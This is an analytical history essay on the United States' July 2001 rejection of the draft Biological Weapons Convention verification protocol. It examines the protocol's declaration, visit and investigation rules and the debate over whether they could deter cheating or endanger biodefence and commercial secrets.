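# The United States' rejection of the Biological Weapons Convention protocol in July 2001

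## The draft protocol and the American decision

On 25 July 2001 the United States told negotiators in Geneva that it would not accept the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and that no redrafting would make it acceptable. The protocol was a legally binding addition meant to strengthen the BWC, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Delegations had spent six and a half years negotiating the draft. Ambassador Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, announced the decision on the third day of the last session before a November conference that many delegations treated as their deadline.

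The BWC came into force in 1975 and had 143 members by 2001, but it had no inspection system. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme for twenty years, and in 1995 an Iraqi programme came to light (Paris 2002). The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the states that keep its official copies, along with Britain and the United States.

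Governments had begun looking for a remedy in 1991, when they asked experts to study possible measures. In September 1994 a special conference of BWC members accepted the experts' conclusion that useful measures existed, according to a commentary by Barbara Rosenberg for the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. The conference created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all BWC members, to negotiate a binding protocol that would "strengthen the effectiveness" and "improve the implementation" of the treaty. The group worked by consensus, so any one government could block a text.

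From 1997, negotiators worked on a "rolling text", a draft with disputed wording in square brackets. In 2001 it still had around 1,400 brackets. The chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, then wrote his own complete compromise and issued it on 30 March. Tóth said he had meant this 210-page "composite text" to leave every delegation unhappy.

### How the composite text would have worked

Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* summarises the draft article by article. Each member state would first have to declare, within 180 days, any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date when the BWC took effect for it, along with its biodefence work (research and preparation to protect people against biological attack) over the previous ten years. It would then submit a declaration every year by 30 April. A state whose declarations were late for long enough would lose access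 to other members' declarations and could eventually lose its vote.

The annual declaration covered laboratories with the highest level of containment for dangerous microbes, certain vaccine plants and biodefence programmes, but most other sites had to be declared only if they exceeded a threshold. According to *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), a laboratory at the next containment level down had to be larger than 100 square metres and to have either made vaccines or other specified products or genetically modified an agent on the protocol's list. Pearson, Dando and Sims, British academics who supported the protocol, thought these limits rightly left out facilities of little relevance.

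Whether a biodefence site had to be declared depended mainly on its size. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reports that a site doing certain kinds of research, such as studying what makes a microbe virulent, had to be declared if it had more than 15 staff. If a state had no sites that large, the threshold dropped to more than two staff. Some delegations feared that this would treat large and small programmes unequally.

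Next came visits by international staff. The draft capped them at 120 a year across the whole world, and between 60 and 90 of those would be "transparency visits" to declared facilities drawn at random. A transparency visit implied no accusation. Its purpose was to raise confidence that a declaration matched what went on at the site, and to encourage states to declare fully. The more facilities a state declared, the likelier it was to receive a visit, within limits:

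- no state would receive more than seven transparency visits in a year;
- every state that declared facilities would receive at least two in five years;
- no single facility would receive more than three in five years.

The United States would host at most seven of these visits a year, however many sites it declared. The host would get 14 days' notice, and the visiting team could have no more than four people. The host would decide how much of the site they saw, and only its own staff could operate the cameras. If it refused access to something, the visitors could not comment on the refusal in their final report, a rule that Rissanen says frustrated some countries. Certain commercial production plants, including those making antibiotics, would be exempt at least until the protocol's first review.

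Some of the 120 visits would go to states that had asked for technical help. Others could clarify a doubtful declaration, though only after a slow procedure. The state that made the declaration would have 30 days to answer questions in writing, and meetings would follow if its answer was unsatisfactory. The head of the new organisation could then suggest that the state offer a visit. If it made no offer within 21 days, the matter would go to the organisation's Executive Council, which could impose a visit by a two-thirds vote if it failed to reach consensus.

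A member that believed another was breaking the BWC could request a challenge investigation. The organisation's director-general would check that the request contained the required information, such as where and when the alleged breach took place. Many Western governments wanted a "red light" rule, under which an investigation would go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it. Many developing countries wanted a "green light" rule, which would require the Council's approval first. Tóth used both rules, depending on the allegation.

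| Allegation | Rule in the Executive Council |
|---|---|
| Weapons used on the requesting state's own territory | Proceeds unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Weapons used on another state's territory | Proceeds unless a simple majority votes to stop it |
| Suspicious disease outbreak on the requesting state's own territory | Proceeds unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
| Suspicious disease outbreak on another state's territory | Proceeds only if a simple majority approves |
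| Breach at a particular facility | Proceeds only if a simple majority approves |

These were majorities of members present and voting. The Council had 51 seats, so if every member voted, sending inspectors to a suspect laboratory would take 26 votes, and blocking an investigation requested by a state that said it had come under biological attack would take 39.

Once a facility investigation was approved, the accused state would get at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival and would have to let it into the site within 108 hours of that notice. Up to 25 inspectors could then work there for 84 hours. In field investigations, which would look into suspected use or outbreaks, a team of 30 could stay for 30 days.

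During both kinds, the host could protect secrets through "managed access", which meant answering the inspectors' questions in some other way. It could shroud equipment or limit the time spent in a room, and in a facility investigation it could refuse to allow sampling. The host also had the final say on how much access the inspectors got. But it had to make "every reasonable and feasible effort" to show by other means that it was complying, and the draft forbade states from using their right to secrecy to hide a breach.

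The draft would have set up an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons to administer the protocol, with about 250 staff and a seat in The Hague or Geneva. A conference of all members would meet annually and could restrict the rights of a state that failed to answer concerns about its conduct. Grave cases could go to the UN Security Council. The organization would also promote scientific cooperation, which was the main attraction for many developing countries. Members would report on their export controls and on exports of certain equipment.

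Under Tóth's formula, the protocol would have taken effect after 65 ratifications spread across six regions. The formula did not require any particular state to ratify, so once the text was open for signature, the United States could have stayed out without stopping other states from going ahead. An American refusal amounted to a veto only while the Ad Hoc Group was still negotiating.

### The review in Washington

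The George W. Bush administration began reviewing its policy on the protocol in February 2001, several weeks before the composite text existed. Mahley, who had also represented the United States in the talks under President Clinton, proposed and led the review. The team consisted of working-level officials from the State, Commerce and Energy Departments, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping Protocol Enforcing Ban of Biologicalweapons*, broadcast in the weeks after the findings leaked.

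At the session of 23 April to 11 May, some forty countries backed Tóth's text as the basis for finishing the talks, while others, including China, Iran and Pakistan, preferred to continue with the rolling text. The American delegation made only one short general statement, on the last day. Other governments were unwilling to make concessions without knowing whether the United States would take part in the bargain. Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* cites an official in Geneva who said that China and others were reluctant to negotiate on Tóth's text for this reason.

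The press first reported on 20 April that Washington would reject the protocol. On 20 May the *New York Times* reported that the review team had found 38 problems with the draft and had recommended that the White House reject it. According to the summary of that story in *US Jeopardises BWC Protocol* (Rissanen 2001), the team had concluded unanimously that the draft would not prevent cheating and that nobody could fix it in time for the November conference. Mahley went further in July, saying that no changes would help. The US position may have hardened in between, or the newspaper may have reported only part of it.

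Officially, nothing had been decided. Tóth went to Washington on 22 May to meet State Department and National Security Council officials, who told him that once the review was over they would work with him on a strategy for the next session. A House of Representatives subcommittee invited Mahley and Owen Sheaks, the State Department's assistant secretary for verification and compliance, to testify on 5 June. The administration did not let either man appear and sent written statements instead.

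Sheaks's statement relied on a distinction between verification and transparency that recurs throughout the American case. In American usage, verification means being able to judge with confidence whether a state is complying with a treaty, while transparency means only that other states have more information about what it is doing. Sheaks told the subcommittee that the protocol would not make the BWC verifiable. He acknowledged that the Clinton administration had sought transparency in the talks, but declined to assess how much the draft would provide or what it might be worth.

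Rissanen, who followed the talks for the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, thought this unfair. She noted that the United States had itself opposed giving the visits any verification role, and its officials now faulted them for failing at verification. Her complaint is strong against Sheaks's testimony but weaker against Mahley, who partly answered it when he met the press in July. He said the talks had "never been" about a verification protocol, because the United States had held since 1991 that the BWC could not be verified. He also said the draft's flaws outweighed any value the extra information might have. NTI, an American security organisation, likewise describes the protocol's main aim as more information and access, though it adds that supporters expected openness to deter cheating by making it harder.

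Mahley testified before the subcommittee on 10 July. He said the government was still "grappling with its final decision", according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). He said senior political officials in the executive branch would decide after weighing his team's analysis together with the political context. The team's reported recommendation had been in the newspapers for seven weeks by then, and the announcement in Geneva came fifteen days later.

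It is still hard to tell from public documents how those senior officials reached their decision. In July 2025 U.S. Right to Know, a Californian investigative group, asked the George W. Bush Presidential Library for its records on the matter. The library identified about 625 pages and 40 electronic files that might be relevant, and said it was still searching for classified records. It later estimated the request would take until about November 2026. The group sued, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) sets out this history.

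By mid-March 2026 the George W. Bush Presidential Library had prepared a first batch of records for release. *Inventory for FOIA Request 2025-0183-F* (2026) lists about 304 pages and ten electronic items, and a National Archives notice shows that archivists withheld nothing from that batch. The papers are mainly letters from members of Congress to the president, reports to Congress on weapons of mass destruction and draft press statements. The electronic items include briefings, speeches by Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, and weekly State Department reports on the talks. The inventory's description mentions neither a report by Mahley's team nor a list of the problems the team found.

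### The statement of 25 July

Mahley's speech appears in full in the Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), a release from the State Department's news service. He began by thanking Tóth and agreed that moving from the rolling text to a compromise had been right. He then announced that the United States would be "unable to support the current text, even with changes", and spent most of the long speech explaining why. He said the United States had looked for a set of amendments that might change its view and had found none.

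Mahley's refusal to accept the composite text "even with changes" did the most damage. Nearly every delegation had complaints about the text, and the session had more than three weeks left to negotiate. If Mahley had presented a list of demands, the other delegations could have tried to meet it. He also ruled out the rolling text, telling reporters that it had the same structure and therefore the same faults.

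He objected that the draft would neither expose nor deter cheats, would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk, and would draw attention to innocent sites. He also said that it lacked provisions the United States needed for Senate ratification, and that other states were using it to try to dismantle export controls, fix the meaning of the BWC's terms and restrict investigations of disease outbreaks.

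Only some of these objections support the claim that the text was past repair. The ratification problems, by Mahley's own account, had solutions that his delegation had explained many times. The attacks on export controls came from particular governments, and Tóth had not adopted their main demands. The claim rested mainly on an argument about biology itself. The negotiators had modelled the protocol on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which relies on declaring and regularly inspecting a limited number of recognisable plants. Mahley said that biological sites of possible concern were far too numerous for that, with thousands or even tens of thousands in the United States alone. He also argued that a biodefence declaration broad enough to be useful would reveal too much, while a narrower one would leave room for concealment. Nine years later, in a passage quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025),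 he was still calling the chemical treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the talks.

At a press conference shortly after the speech, the first questioner thought Mahley had called the inspection scheme "fatally flawed" and likened this to the American position on the Kyoto climate agreement. Mahley replied that he had gone through his speech carefully and the phrase was not in it. He was right, though he had described the draft's "inherent flaw" and called its model "seriously flawed".

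The Washington File's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) records that Mahley also distinguished "the protocol" from "a protocol". The United States would not support the current draft, but it did not rule out a future protocol. That protocol would have to be "radically different", and he saw no chance of writing one in the next four weeks. Asked whether his government wanted a protocol at all, he called the question hypothetical, but said he knew that having no protocol was better than having this one. When a reporter asked whether the draft was now "formally dead", he said that was for the Ad Hoc Group to decide. A reporter then objected that a draft needing consensus was "effectively dead in the water" without American support, and asked whether the process might start again. Mahley said that was a matter for the November conference, where BWC members were to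 review the treaty.

A senior official in Washington was blunter the same day, telling reporters anonymously that the draft had "zero benefits" and that the administration would prefer to "close this chapter". The official counted 37 problems, one fewer than the *Times* had reported in May, and said that the agencies were unanimous on all of them and that the Clinton administration had raised the same concerns. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001), which reports the briefing, gives three broad risks, to biodefence, commercial secrets and export controls, but does not list the 37 problems.

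Neither man had a replacement for the protocol ready. Mahley mentioned codes of ethics, stronger export controls and better resistance to disease, and said he hoped to have proposals ready by November.

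## Could the protocol have caught cheats?

Edward Lacey, Sheaks's principal deputy at the State Department, had set out most of the American argument about biology to the House subcommittee on 10 July. Mahley testified alongside him, as did James Leonard, a former ambassador who had helped negotiate the BWC and wanted the protocol finished.

### The American argument

In the prepared statement in International Information Programs' *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol* (2001), Lacey started from the wording of the BWC. The treaty bans work on biological agents for hostile purposes but allows, and even encourages, the same work for peaceful ones. Judging whether a state is complying therefore requires judging its intent. The equipment rarely shows that intent, because nearly all of it is dual-use, with both peaceful and hostile uses. Lacey thought it usually took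 a source with direct knowledge of a programme to establish its purpose.

He also said that a militarily useful chemical arsenal needs many tons of agent, while a comparable biological one needs only pounds. The equipment to make that much could fit in a small space inside an ordinary building, so nothing visible from outside would identify the site.

Lacey then argued that, under Tóth's text, states would declare only a small fraction of the sites capable of weapons work, since a full list would include breweries, yogurt makers and university laboratories. A cheat would leave its weapons site off the list or hide the work inside a legitimate declared site. Visitors would reach few of the declared sites, and the host could easily clean up or conceal forbidden work at those.

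Challenge investigations would probably have come too late. The new organisation would have needed time to approve the request and send a team, and the accused state could have used that time to remove the evidence. If anything incriminating remained, the state could have claimed a peaceful purpose for it or used its managed access rights to keep the inspectors away.

In Geneva, Mahley added that the many thousands of relevant American sites changed so often that no list of them would stay accurate. States would declare what he called an "almost randomly-selected" set of them, and visitors would see a random sample of that set. He called the result "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also go to the countries least likely to be building weapons, because they had most of the biology. According to the Washington File text of his speech, American officials had considered the most intrusive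 inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

### The odds of a visit

As an invented example, suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 200 of them and receives ten random visits a year. A relevant site picked at random then has a 0.1% chance of a visit in any year (10 in 10,000), which is the kind of figure Mahley had in mind.

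A government planning a weapons programme would choose its site deliberately. If it used an undeclared site, the chance of a visit would be zero. At a declared site the chance would be 5% a year (10 visits among 200 sites), and the chance of at least one visit in ten years would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With seven visits a year, the most that the draft allowed in any one country, the ten-year chance would fall to about 30%.

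The odds of exposure would be lower than these odds of a visit, because the host would control what the visitors saw and they could not take samples. Even so, a cheat would have good reason to avoid declared sites, and random visits would mainly push forbidden work to undeclared ones.

Lacey agreed that this would happen and thought it made the visits useless, because a cheat could "remove any risk" from them by moving to an undeclared site. Douglas MacEachin drew the opposite conclusion. He had been the CIA's deputy director for intelligence and, as Dando and Whitby note, had earlier run the US government's arms control intelligence staff. Rosenberg summarises his argument in *Allergic Reaction* (2001). A commercial plant is the ideal cover for a weapons programme. It makes the work easier to run and gives an innocent reason for buying the equipment. A cheat that had to declare the plant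 would not risk a visit, so it would have to work secretly at an undeclared site, without that cover. If anyone noticed suspicious activity there, other states could watch the site closely, ask for clarification or request a challenge investigation.

MacEachin's argument works only if countries had to declare the sites best suited to hiding a weapons program. Rosenberg herself says the draft exempted most pharmaceutical plants from declaration, so a cheat might still have found a working commercial plant that no visitor would enter. She blames the United States for part of this gap. In 2001 it decided to oppose declaring any production plants except those making vaccines, and its officials then complained that the draft did not cover all the relevant sites.

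Mahley's other claim, that the declared sites were an almost random selection, is harder to defend. As Pearson, Dando and Sims point out in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), the negotiators had tried to pick the most relevant sites. They had started from categories that BWC members, including the United States, had agreed in 1986 and 1991 to report on voluntarily. Surveys by several governments had suggested that the lists would be short: 30 to 50 sites in Canada, about 40 in Italy and about 50 in the five Nordic countries together. However, even a short, well-chosen list would miss a cheat who deliberately worked outside it.

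### The chemical weapons model

Mahley objected to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) as a model because of how states make chemical weapons. The ingredients also have legitimate uses, he said, but economics limits the number of plants that produce them. Because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive, those plants need equipment that inspectors can recognise. The CWC could therefore cover every such plant with declarations and regular visits. If an undeclared plant of this kind were found, the failure to declare it would be suspicious in itself.

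In Mahley's view, none of this applies to biology. Almost any biological facility of a reasonable size could be used for weapons work, so the existence of an undeclared one is not evidence of a weapons programme. Visiting even the declared sites as regularly as CWC inspectors visited chemical plants would require a larger and more skilled organisation than any delegation was willing to consider.

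Pearson and colleagues replied that Mahley had overstated how thorough the CWC was. It exempts plants that make less than a set quantity of a listed chemical, and plants that could make such a chemical but do not. They also compared how often inspectors would visit under each treaty, using the CWC organisation's plans for 2000 and assuming that states would declare 2,500 biological sites worldwide. The CWC puts chemicals of concern on three lists, called schedules, with the most dangerous on the first, and also covers ordinary plants that make organic chemicals.

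| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections a year | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC, Schedule 1 chemicals | 35 | 25 | about 70% |
| CWC, Schedule 2 chemicals | 178 | 67 | 38% |
| CWC, Schedule 3 chemicals | 429 | 34 | 8% |
| CWC, other organic chemical plants | 5,500 | 6 | 0.1% |
| Protocol, declared biological sites | 2,500 (assumed) | 90 (the maximum) | 3.6% |

Mahley's description fits the top two rows. CWC inspectors planned to visit a far smaller share of the thousands of ordinary chemical plants than the share of sites the protocol's visitors would have covered, although the CWC inspections of these plants had started only in May 2000 and were likely to increase. The United States had therefore already joined a treaty that included random sampling of a large number of dual-use plants.

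The Bradford group were less convincing when they argued that chemical plants are not so recognisable. They cited Iraq, which made chemical agents when it needed them instead of storing them, and binary weapons, which mix less toxic ingredients shortly before use. These are real exceptions, but chemical weapons still require tons of agent, compared with pounds for biological weapons. Leonard, who supported the protocol, told the subcommittee that biological weapons were "much more difficult" to verify than chemical or nuclear ones.

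### Leonard's reply

Leonard nonetheless thought Lacey had misidentified the difficulty. The House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002), the hearing transcript, records his objection that intent and dual use are also problems for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the CWC. Nuclear science and chemistry both have peaceful and hostile uses, he argued, and inspectors had found reasonably satisfactory ways to deal with that.

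He asked whether the protocol would let the United States detect a secret programme in advance with confidence, or make detection certain enough that nobody would consider starting one, and answered "absolutely not" to both. He also thought the draft should have been more intrusive. But he argued that deterrence does not need high confidence of detection. A government deciding whether to cheat has to consider the consequences of exposure as well as its likelihood, and it may decide against cheating even when the chance of detection is too low for any inspector to call reliable.

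Leonard described the decision from the cheat's point of view. Moving the work to a secret site would not make it safe, because someone who knew about it might defect, perhaps with samples, and another state could then request an investigation of that site. He said that governments that build such weapons often command little loyalty and constantly have to worry about defections. Cleaning up a declared site was also risky, since the cleaners might miss something. He added that foreign governments tend to believe the United States knows far more than it does, which would make them even more cautious.

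Leonard's point about defectors fits Lacey's own evidence. Lacey had said that human sources were essential for detecting violations, and that American intelligence had identified the Soviet and Iraqi programmes after years of work. Under the BWC alone, a government with such a source could consult the accused state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia still has one. The draft protocol would also have let that government ask for inspectors at a named address. Rosenberg likewise wrote that intelligence and the protocol would work together, with visits either removing suspicions or raising new ones that national agencies could then pursue.

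Dennis Kucinich, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pressed Leonard on whether inspectors could catch a cheat who had cleaned up. Leonard cited UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Its inspectors had found traces of forbidden work at sites that Iraq had tried to clean. They had also found large stocks of material for growing microbes and asked what it was for. The Iraqis replied that someone had accidentally added a zero to the purchase order, so they had received ten times what they needed.

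The inspectors in this example noticed that the quantity did not match the stated purpose, and the poor explanation gave them a reason to keep looking. They did not have to find a weapon or prove intent. Rosenberg says UNSCOM's staff were good at spotting such mismatches, although conclusive proof was harder to get.

But UNSCOM worked in a defeated country under a Security Council mandate, while a transparency visit would have lasted two days at most, with the host in control. Leonard's example is better evidence for challenge investigations, which would have had larger teams, more time and more access, than for random visits. At an earlier hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Christopher Shays, had drawn the opposite lesson from UNSCOM's experience in Iraq, that a determined state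 could easily frustrate inspectors.

Rosenberg's own example, the 1979 anthrax outbreak near the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, also concerned challenge investigations. The outbreak killed 64 people (Yang 2014, *Biological Inspections in Iraq*). The United States blamed a weapons plant, while the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Rosenberg thinks a request for an investigation would have been politically possible, and that Moscow would have had to refuse access in open defiance of the treaty. Under Tóth's rules, however, an investigation of an outbreak in another country needed a majority vote in the Executive Council, which the United States could not have counted on winning during the Cold War.

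Leonard also expected that a government seeking biological weapons would stay out of the protocol rather than join and cheat. The protocol would have given inspectors no access to such a state, but staying out might still have made the state more conspicuous. Mahley accepted at the same hearing that staying outside a widely supported agreement is politically damaging.

### Verification and deterrence

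Lacey and Leonard mostly addressed different questions. Lacey considered whether the protocol could verify compliance, and Leonard agreed with him that it could not. When a congressman asked whether the protocol would therefore be worthless, Lacey said that it might well have other benefits but that these were outside his responsibility.

Rosenberg overstated her case when she called the complaint about catching cheats a "straw man" because nobody had claimed that the protocol would make the BWC verifiable in the American sense. In 1999 NATO's leaders, including President Clinton, called for a protocol with "effective verification measures", and the G8 communiqué of July 2000 referred to a "Verification Protocol". Pearson and colleagues quote both texts as evidence of earlier American support. Still, Rissanen's complaint about Sheaks's testimony applies equally to Lacey's.

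Mahley addressed deterrence directly, saying that the sampling scheme provided nothing "remotely resembling a deterrent function", so Rosenberg's criticism does not refute his statement. The two sides disagreed about whether random visits would deter cheats, and neither had much evidence about how a real government would respond. Pearson and colleagues rated the deterrent effect of random visits "good" and that of investigations "high", but these were their own judgements. They also objected that there was nothing in the Ad Hoc Group's mandate about uncovering illicit activity. This objection does not help their case much, since they accepted deterrence as an aim, and a system that can never expose cheating would do little to deter it.

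The American case was weakest on challenge investigations. Lacey conceded in his written statement that they "could help to deter cheating", though when Shays asked him about hostile states demanding inspections of American plants, he said he saw "no utility whatsoever" in such inspections. Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that investigations were the most important on-site measure, because they would deter states from developing weapons and complicate the work of those that tried. In the July statement he still called the ability to examine the effects of a weapons programme, including disease outbreaks, "an important capability for any Protocol regime". His argument about randomness does not apply to investigations, because another state names the site, and he did not argue separately there that investigations would fail to deter.

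### What the trials showed

Practice inspections could have tested some of these claims. Other governments ran them and reported the results to the Ad Hoc Group. Pearson and colleagues list eleven practice visits, in papers dated from July 1996 to December 2000. Nine were at vaccine, pharmaceutical or other industrial sites, in countries including Britain, Germany, Switzerland and Iran. The other two were at biodefence facilities in Spain and Australia. Rosenberg counts twelve visits and says that half involved more than one country or had foreign observers. She says every visit led to the conclusion that visits not prompted by an accusation would strengthen the BWC and increase confidence in compliance, and that the hosts could protect confidential information.

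These results show that the visits were workable. They are weaker evidence that visits would have caught cheats, because the hosts had volunteered and presumably had nothing to hide. A test of Lacey's argument would have required a host to conceal a mock weapons programme and challenge the visitors to find it, and Rosenberg does not mention any such trial.

The American exercises might have provided evidence for the other side. Alan Zelicoff, a senior scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, told the subcommittee on 5 June that the United States had run mock inspections. He accused a few junior officials on President Clinton's National Security Council of trying to suppress the results, and said they wanted a protocol modelled on the CWC.

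A congressman read this charge to Mahley at the July hearing. Mahley neither confirmed nor denied the suppression, and called it a perception that Zelicoff sincerely held. He said that activities at government facilities had "raised some of those ambiguities", by which he meant the difficulty of telling from a site inspection what people intended to do there. He did not say how many exercises there had been, how the teams had conducted them or what the ambiguities were.

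Rosenberg hoped that visits would raise useful suspicions. If inspectors had left innocent American laboratories still unsure of the laboratories' purpose, that would count against her hope. Nearly all the declared sites would be innocent, so even occasional false alarms could outnumber the real ones. But Mahley's brief remark is too vague to establish that inspectors left with such doubts. Other delegations could not check it, because the United States gave the negotiators no official report on any trial of its own.

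Mahley also said that his government had run no official trials at American drug companies. The companies were wary because publishing the results would have shown a firm's operations to its competitors. The government was more willing to practise for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Susan Koch of the Defense Department told the September 2000 hearing that the armed services had rehearsed for challenge inspections, and that her department was organising a mock one for 2001 with real international inspectors.

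After the rejection, the editorial *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), in a Harvard and Sussex journal on chemical and biological weapons, proposed that governments run joint trials at biodefence and industrial sites. The trials would use Tóth's text as a starting point and cover declarations and visits first and investigations later, so that all sides could base their arguments on the same experience. In 2004 a group of American industry experts brought together by CSIS, a Washington research institute, proposed its own methods for monitoring company sites and wanted to test them.

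## Did the protocol endanger biodefence, company secrets and export controls?

On 25 July the senior official quoted by Kellerhals said the protocol had "zero benefits" and posed risks to biodefence, company secrets and export controls. Even small risks would justify rejecting a protocol with no benefits, but if it had some value as a deterrent, the size of each risk matters.

Two weeks earlier, Mahley had told the House subcommittee that no safeguard completely removes the risk of letting outsiders into a site that holds secrets. He said the government had to weigh that risk against what it would learn from visits in other countries.

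### Biodefence

In the written testimony published by International Information Programs, Mahley warned that unclassified declarations could give a hostile state or a terrorist a "roadmap" to American vulnerabilities. According to the House Committee on Government Reform's transcript of the hearing, John Tierney, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked him whether this was still true given the protections in Tóth's text. Mahley said the negotiators had removed the most obvious traps, but that separate declarations could still be dangerous when combined.

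One declaration would identify a site as a biodefence facility, and another would report that the same site worked with agents on the protocol's list. Anyone who matched the two could see which agents American biodefence staff were handling. Mahley reasoned that the United States was preparing to defend against these agents, so an attacker would pick a different one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the protocol listed 50 agents and American biodefence sites declared work on 15 of them. An attacker would then look for a weapon among the other 35. Mahley added that the biodefence programme kept changing, so it was hard to predict what future declarations would reveal.

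An attacker could rely on this reasoning only if the declarations were complete, and they would not have been. Pearson and colleagues point out that the United States had argued that only the larger biodefence sites should make full declarations. Smaller sites would be listed with few details and receive no follow-up visits, so work on a "missing" agent might be going on at one of them. An agent might also be missing because a good vaccine already existed and nobody needed to do more research. These gaps reduce the risk but do not remove it, because an attacker might find even an unreliable list useful.

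The United States had proposed versions of both parts of the combination. Pearson and colleagues list an American paper of 2 October 1998 with detailed wording for biodefence declarations, and another of 5 October with a list of agents. American officials may have noticed only afterwards what the two would reveal together. In that case they could have asked for a narrow amendment, such as exempting biodefence sites from listing their agents. In Geneva, Mahley objected to such exclusions in general, saying that each one gave cheats more room to hide. When Tierney asked for other examples of dangerous combinations, Mahley could not think of one on the spot and offered to look for some.

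Leonard told the subcommittee that nothing in the draft would impede biodefence, which he said depends almost entirely on each country's health system. Pearson and colleagues cited Article 13 of the draft, which, like the CWC, protected every state's right to research, produce and use means of protection.

Neither reply answers Mahley's argument, because he was worried about what the declarations would reveal, and a right to do research does not keep the research secret. Pearson and colleagues gave a better answer, pointing out that other countries with biodefence programmes had studied the same provisions and accepted them, and that the United States already published more about its programme than any other country. But Mahley thought that the United States had the most to lose because its programme was the largest that any delegation had described, and that the same was true of the allies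 with whom it shared the results.

Even so, Mahley did not want to keep biodefence out of the protocol. He told Dennis Kucinich that nobody would believe the United States was being transparent if it exempted all its biodefence sites. He instead wanted tight control over what visitors could do at them.

### The secret projects

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the rejection, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* that the United States had been doing secret biodefence research that some officials thought came close to breaking the BWC. In Project Clear Vision, the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb that it feared was for sale abroad. The model had no fuse, and the testers used harmless substances in place of germs. In Project Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to make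 a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had already created, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it. Pentagon experts had also built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment available on the open market.

The Bush administration said all this work was defensive and consistent with the BWC. Some officials in the Clinton administration had been less sure. The BWC lets states keep biological agents for protective purposes, but its ban on weapons and means of delivery contains no such exception, so the model bomb was the hardest project to justify.

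Critics of the rejection now suspected that Washington had turned down a system of declarations and visits because it had something to hide. There is some evidence for this, as the article cited administration officials who said that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

But these officials were anonymous, and they may have meant biodefence secrets in general, which Mahley had publicly cited as a reason. Clear Vision had also begun under President Clinton, whose administration kept negotiating, so the secret work did not in itself make rejection necessary. Mahley's review might show how much these projects influenced the decision. When Tierney asked for a copy at the July hearing, Mahley said that it was classified but that he expected to provide one.

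The protocol might have made part of this work public, because a first declaration would have had to cover ten years of biodefence work, including Clear Vision. Pearson and colleagues say the draft did not require states to disclose national security information, so the United States might have made its declaration without describing the bomb.

The editorial *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, published the same month, addressed the same problem without naming the projects. It argued that a government would generally reassure other states by routinely declaring where its biodefence sites were and what kind of work they did. If the same facts were leaked, they could give more influence to officials elsewhere who wanted to start forbidden work. On this view, secrecy also carried a security risk, which Mahley did not consider in his speech.

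### Company secrets

A visitor could learn something valuable without seeing a formula. In the Washington File text of his speech, Mahley said that a plant's overall capacity reveals the size of the company's market and its likely profit. For example, a rival who knew the volume of the tanks set aside for a new vaccine could estimate how many doses the company expected to sell. The layout of the equipment might also show how the company produced more or did so more efficiently. In his testimony, Mahley added that a rival with this kind of information could avoid the enormous cost of early research, including the cost of products that fail.

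Because such details look innocent, a company would have to use the draft's safeguards extensively to protect them. Even then, Mahley said, it could not be sure that visitors had deduced nothing. Using the safeguards might also attract suspicion, since covering equipment and closing doors can make a company look as though it is hiding a weapons programme. Hostile governments or competitors could then make false accusations, and the company might lose business before it could disprove them.

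The draft partly addressed this by barring visitors from commenting in their final report on a host's refusal to show them something. That would have kept the refusal out of the official record, but the visitors could still have drawn their own conclusions.

Visitors could not take samples, and the site controlled their access, as Mahley confirmed to Tierney. Both rules limited what visitors could learn. The sampling ban mattered particularly to companies that had developed their own strains of microbes, because a sample could reveal the strain. Most drug plants were exempt from declarations, and Rosenberg adds that declarations would contain no confidential information.

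Pearson and colleagues also compared the visits with the inspections that American companies already received. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carried out about 22,000 a year. The protocol would have added at most seven visits to the whole country, and Pearson and colleagues expected perhaps four of these to go to industry. This shows that the visits would have been a small burden, but it is weaker evidence about leaks, because FDA inspectors work for the American government and the protocol's visitors would have come from an international body. Rosenberg makes a closer comparison, noting that countries importing American medicines already sent their own inspectors to the plants that made them.

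The best evidence against Mahley's claim is his own earlier testimony. In September 2000 he told the same subcommittee that the United States had so far lost no sensitive information through CWC inspections at military sites and private companies. Pearson and colleagues quote him as "confident" that the government could achieve equal protection for biological sites by the time a protocol was in place. Ten months later he said the safeguards were inadequate. The two statements can be reconciled, because he was first predicting what the government could achieve and later judging a finished draft. But the draft's random visits were less intrusive than the CWC's routine inspections, and he did not explain why the good record of those inspections no longer counted as evidence.

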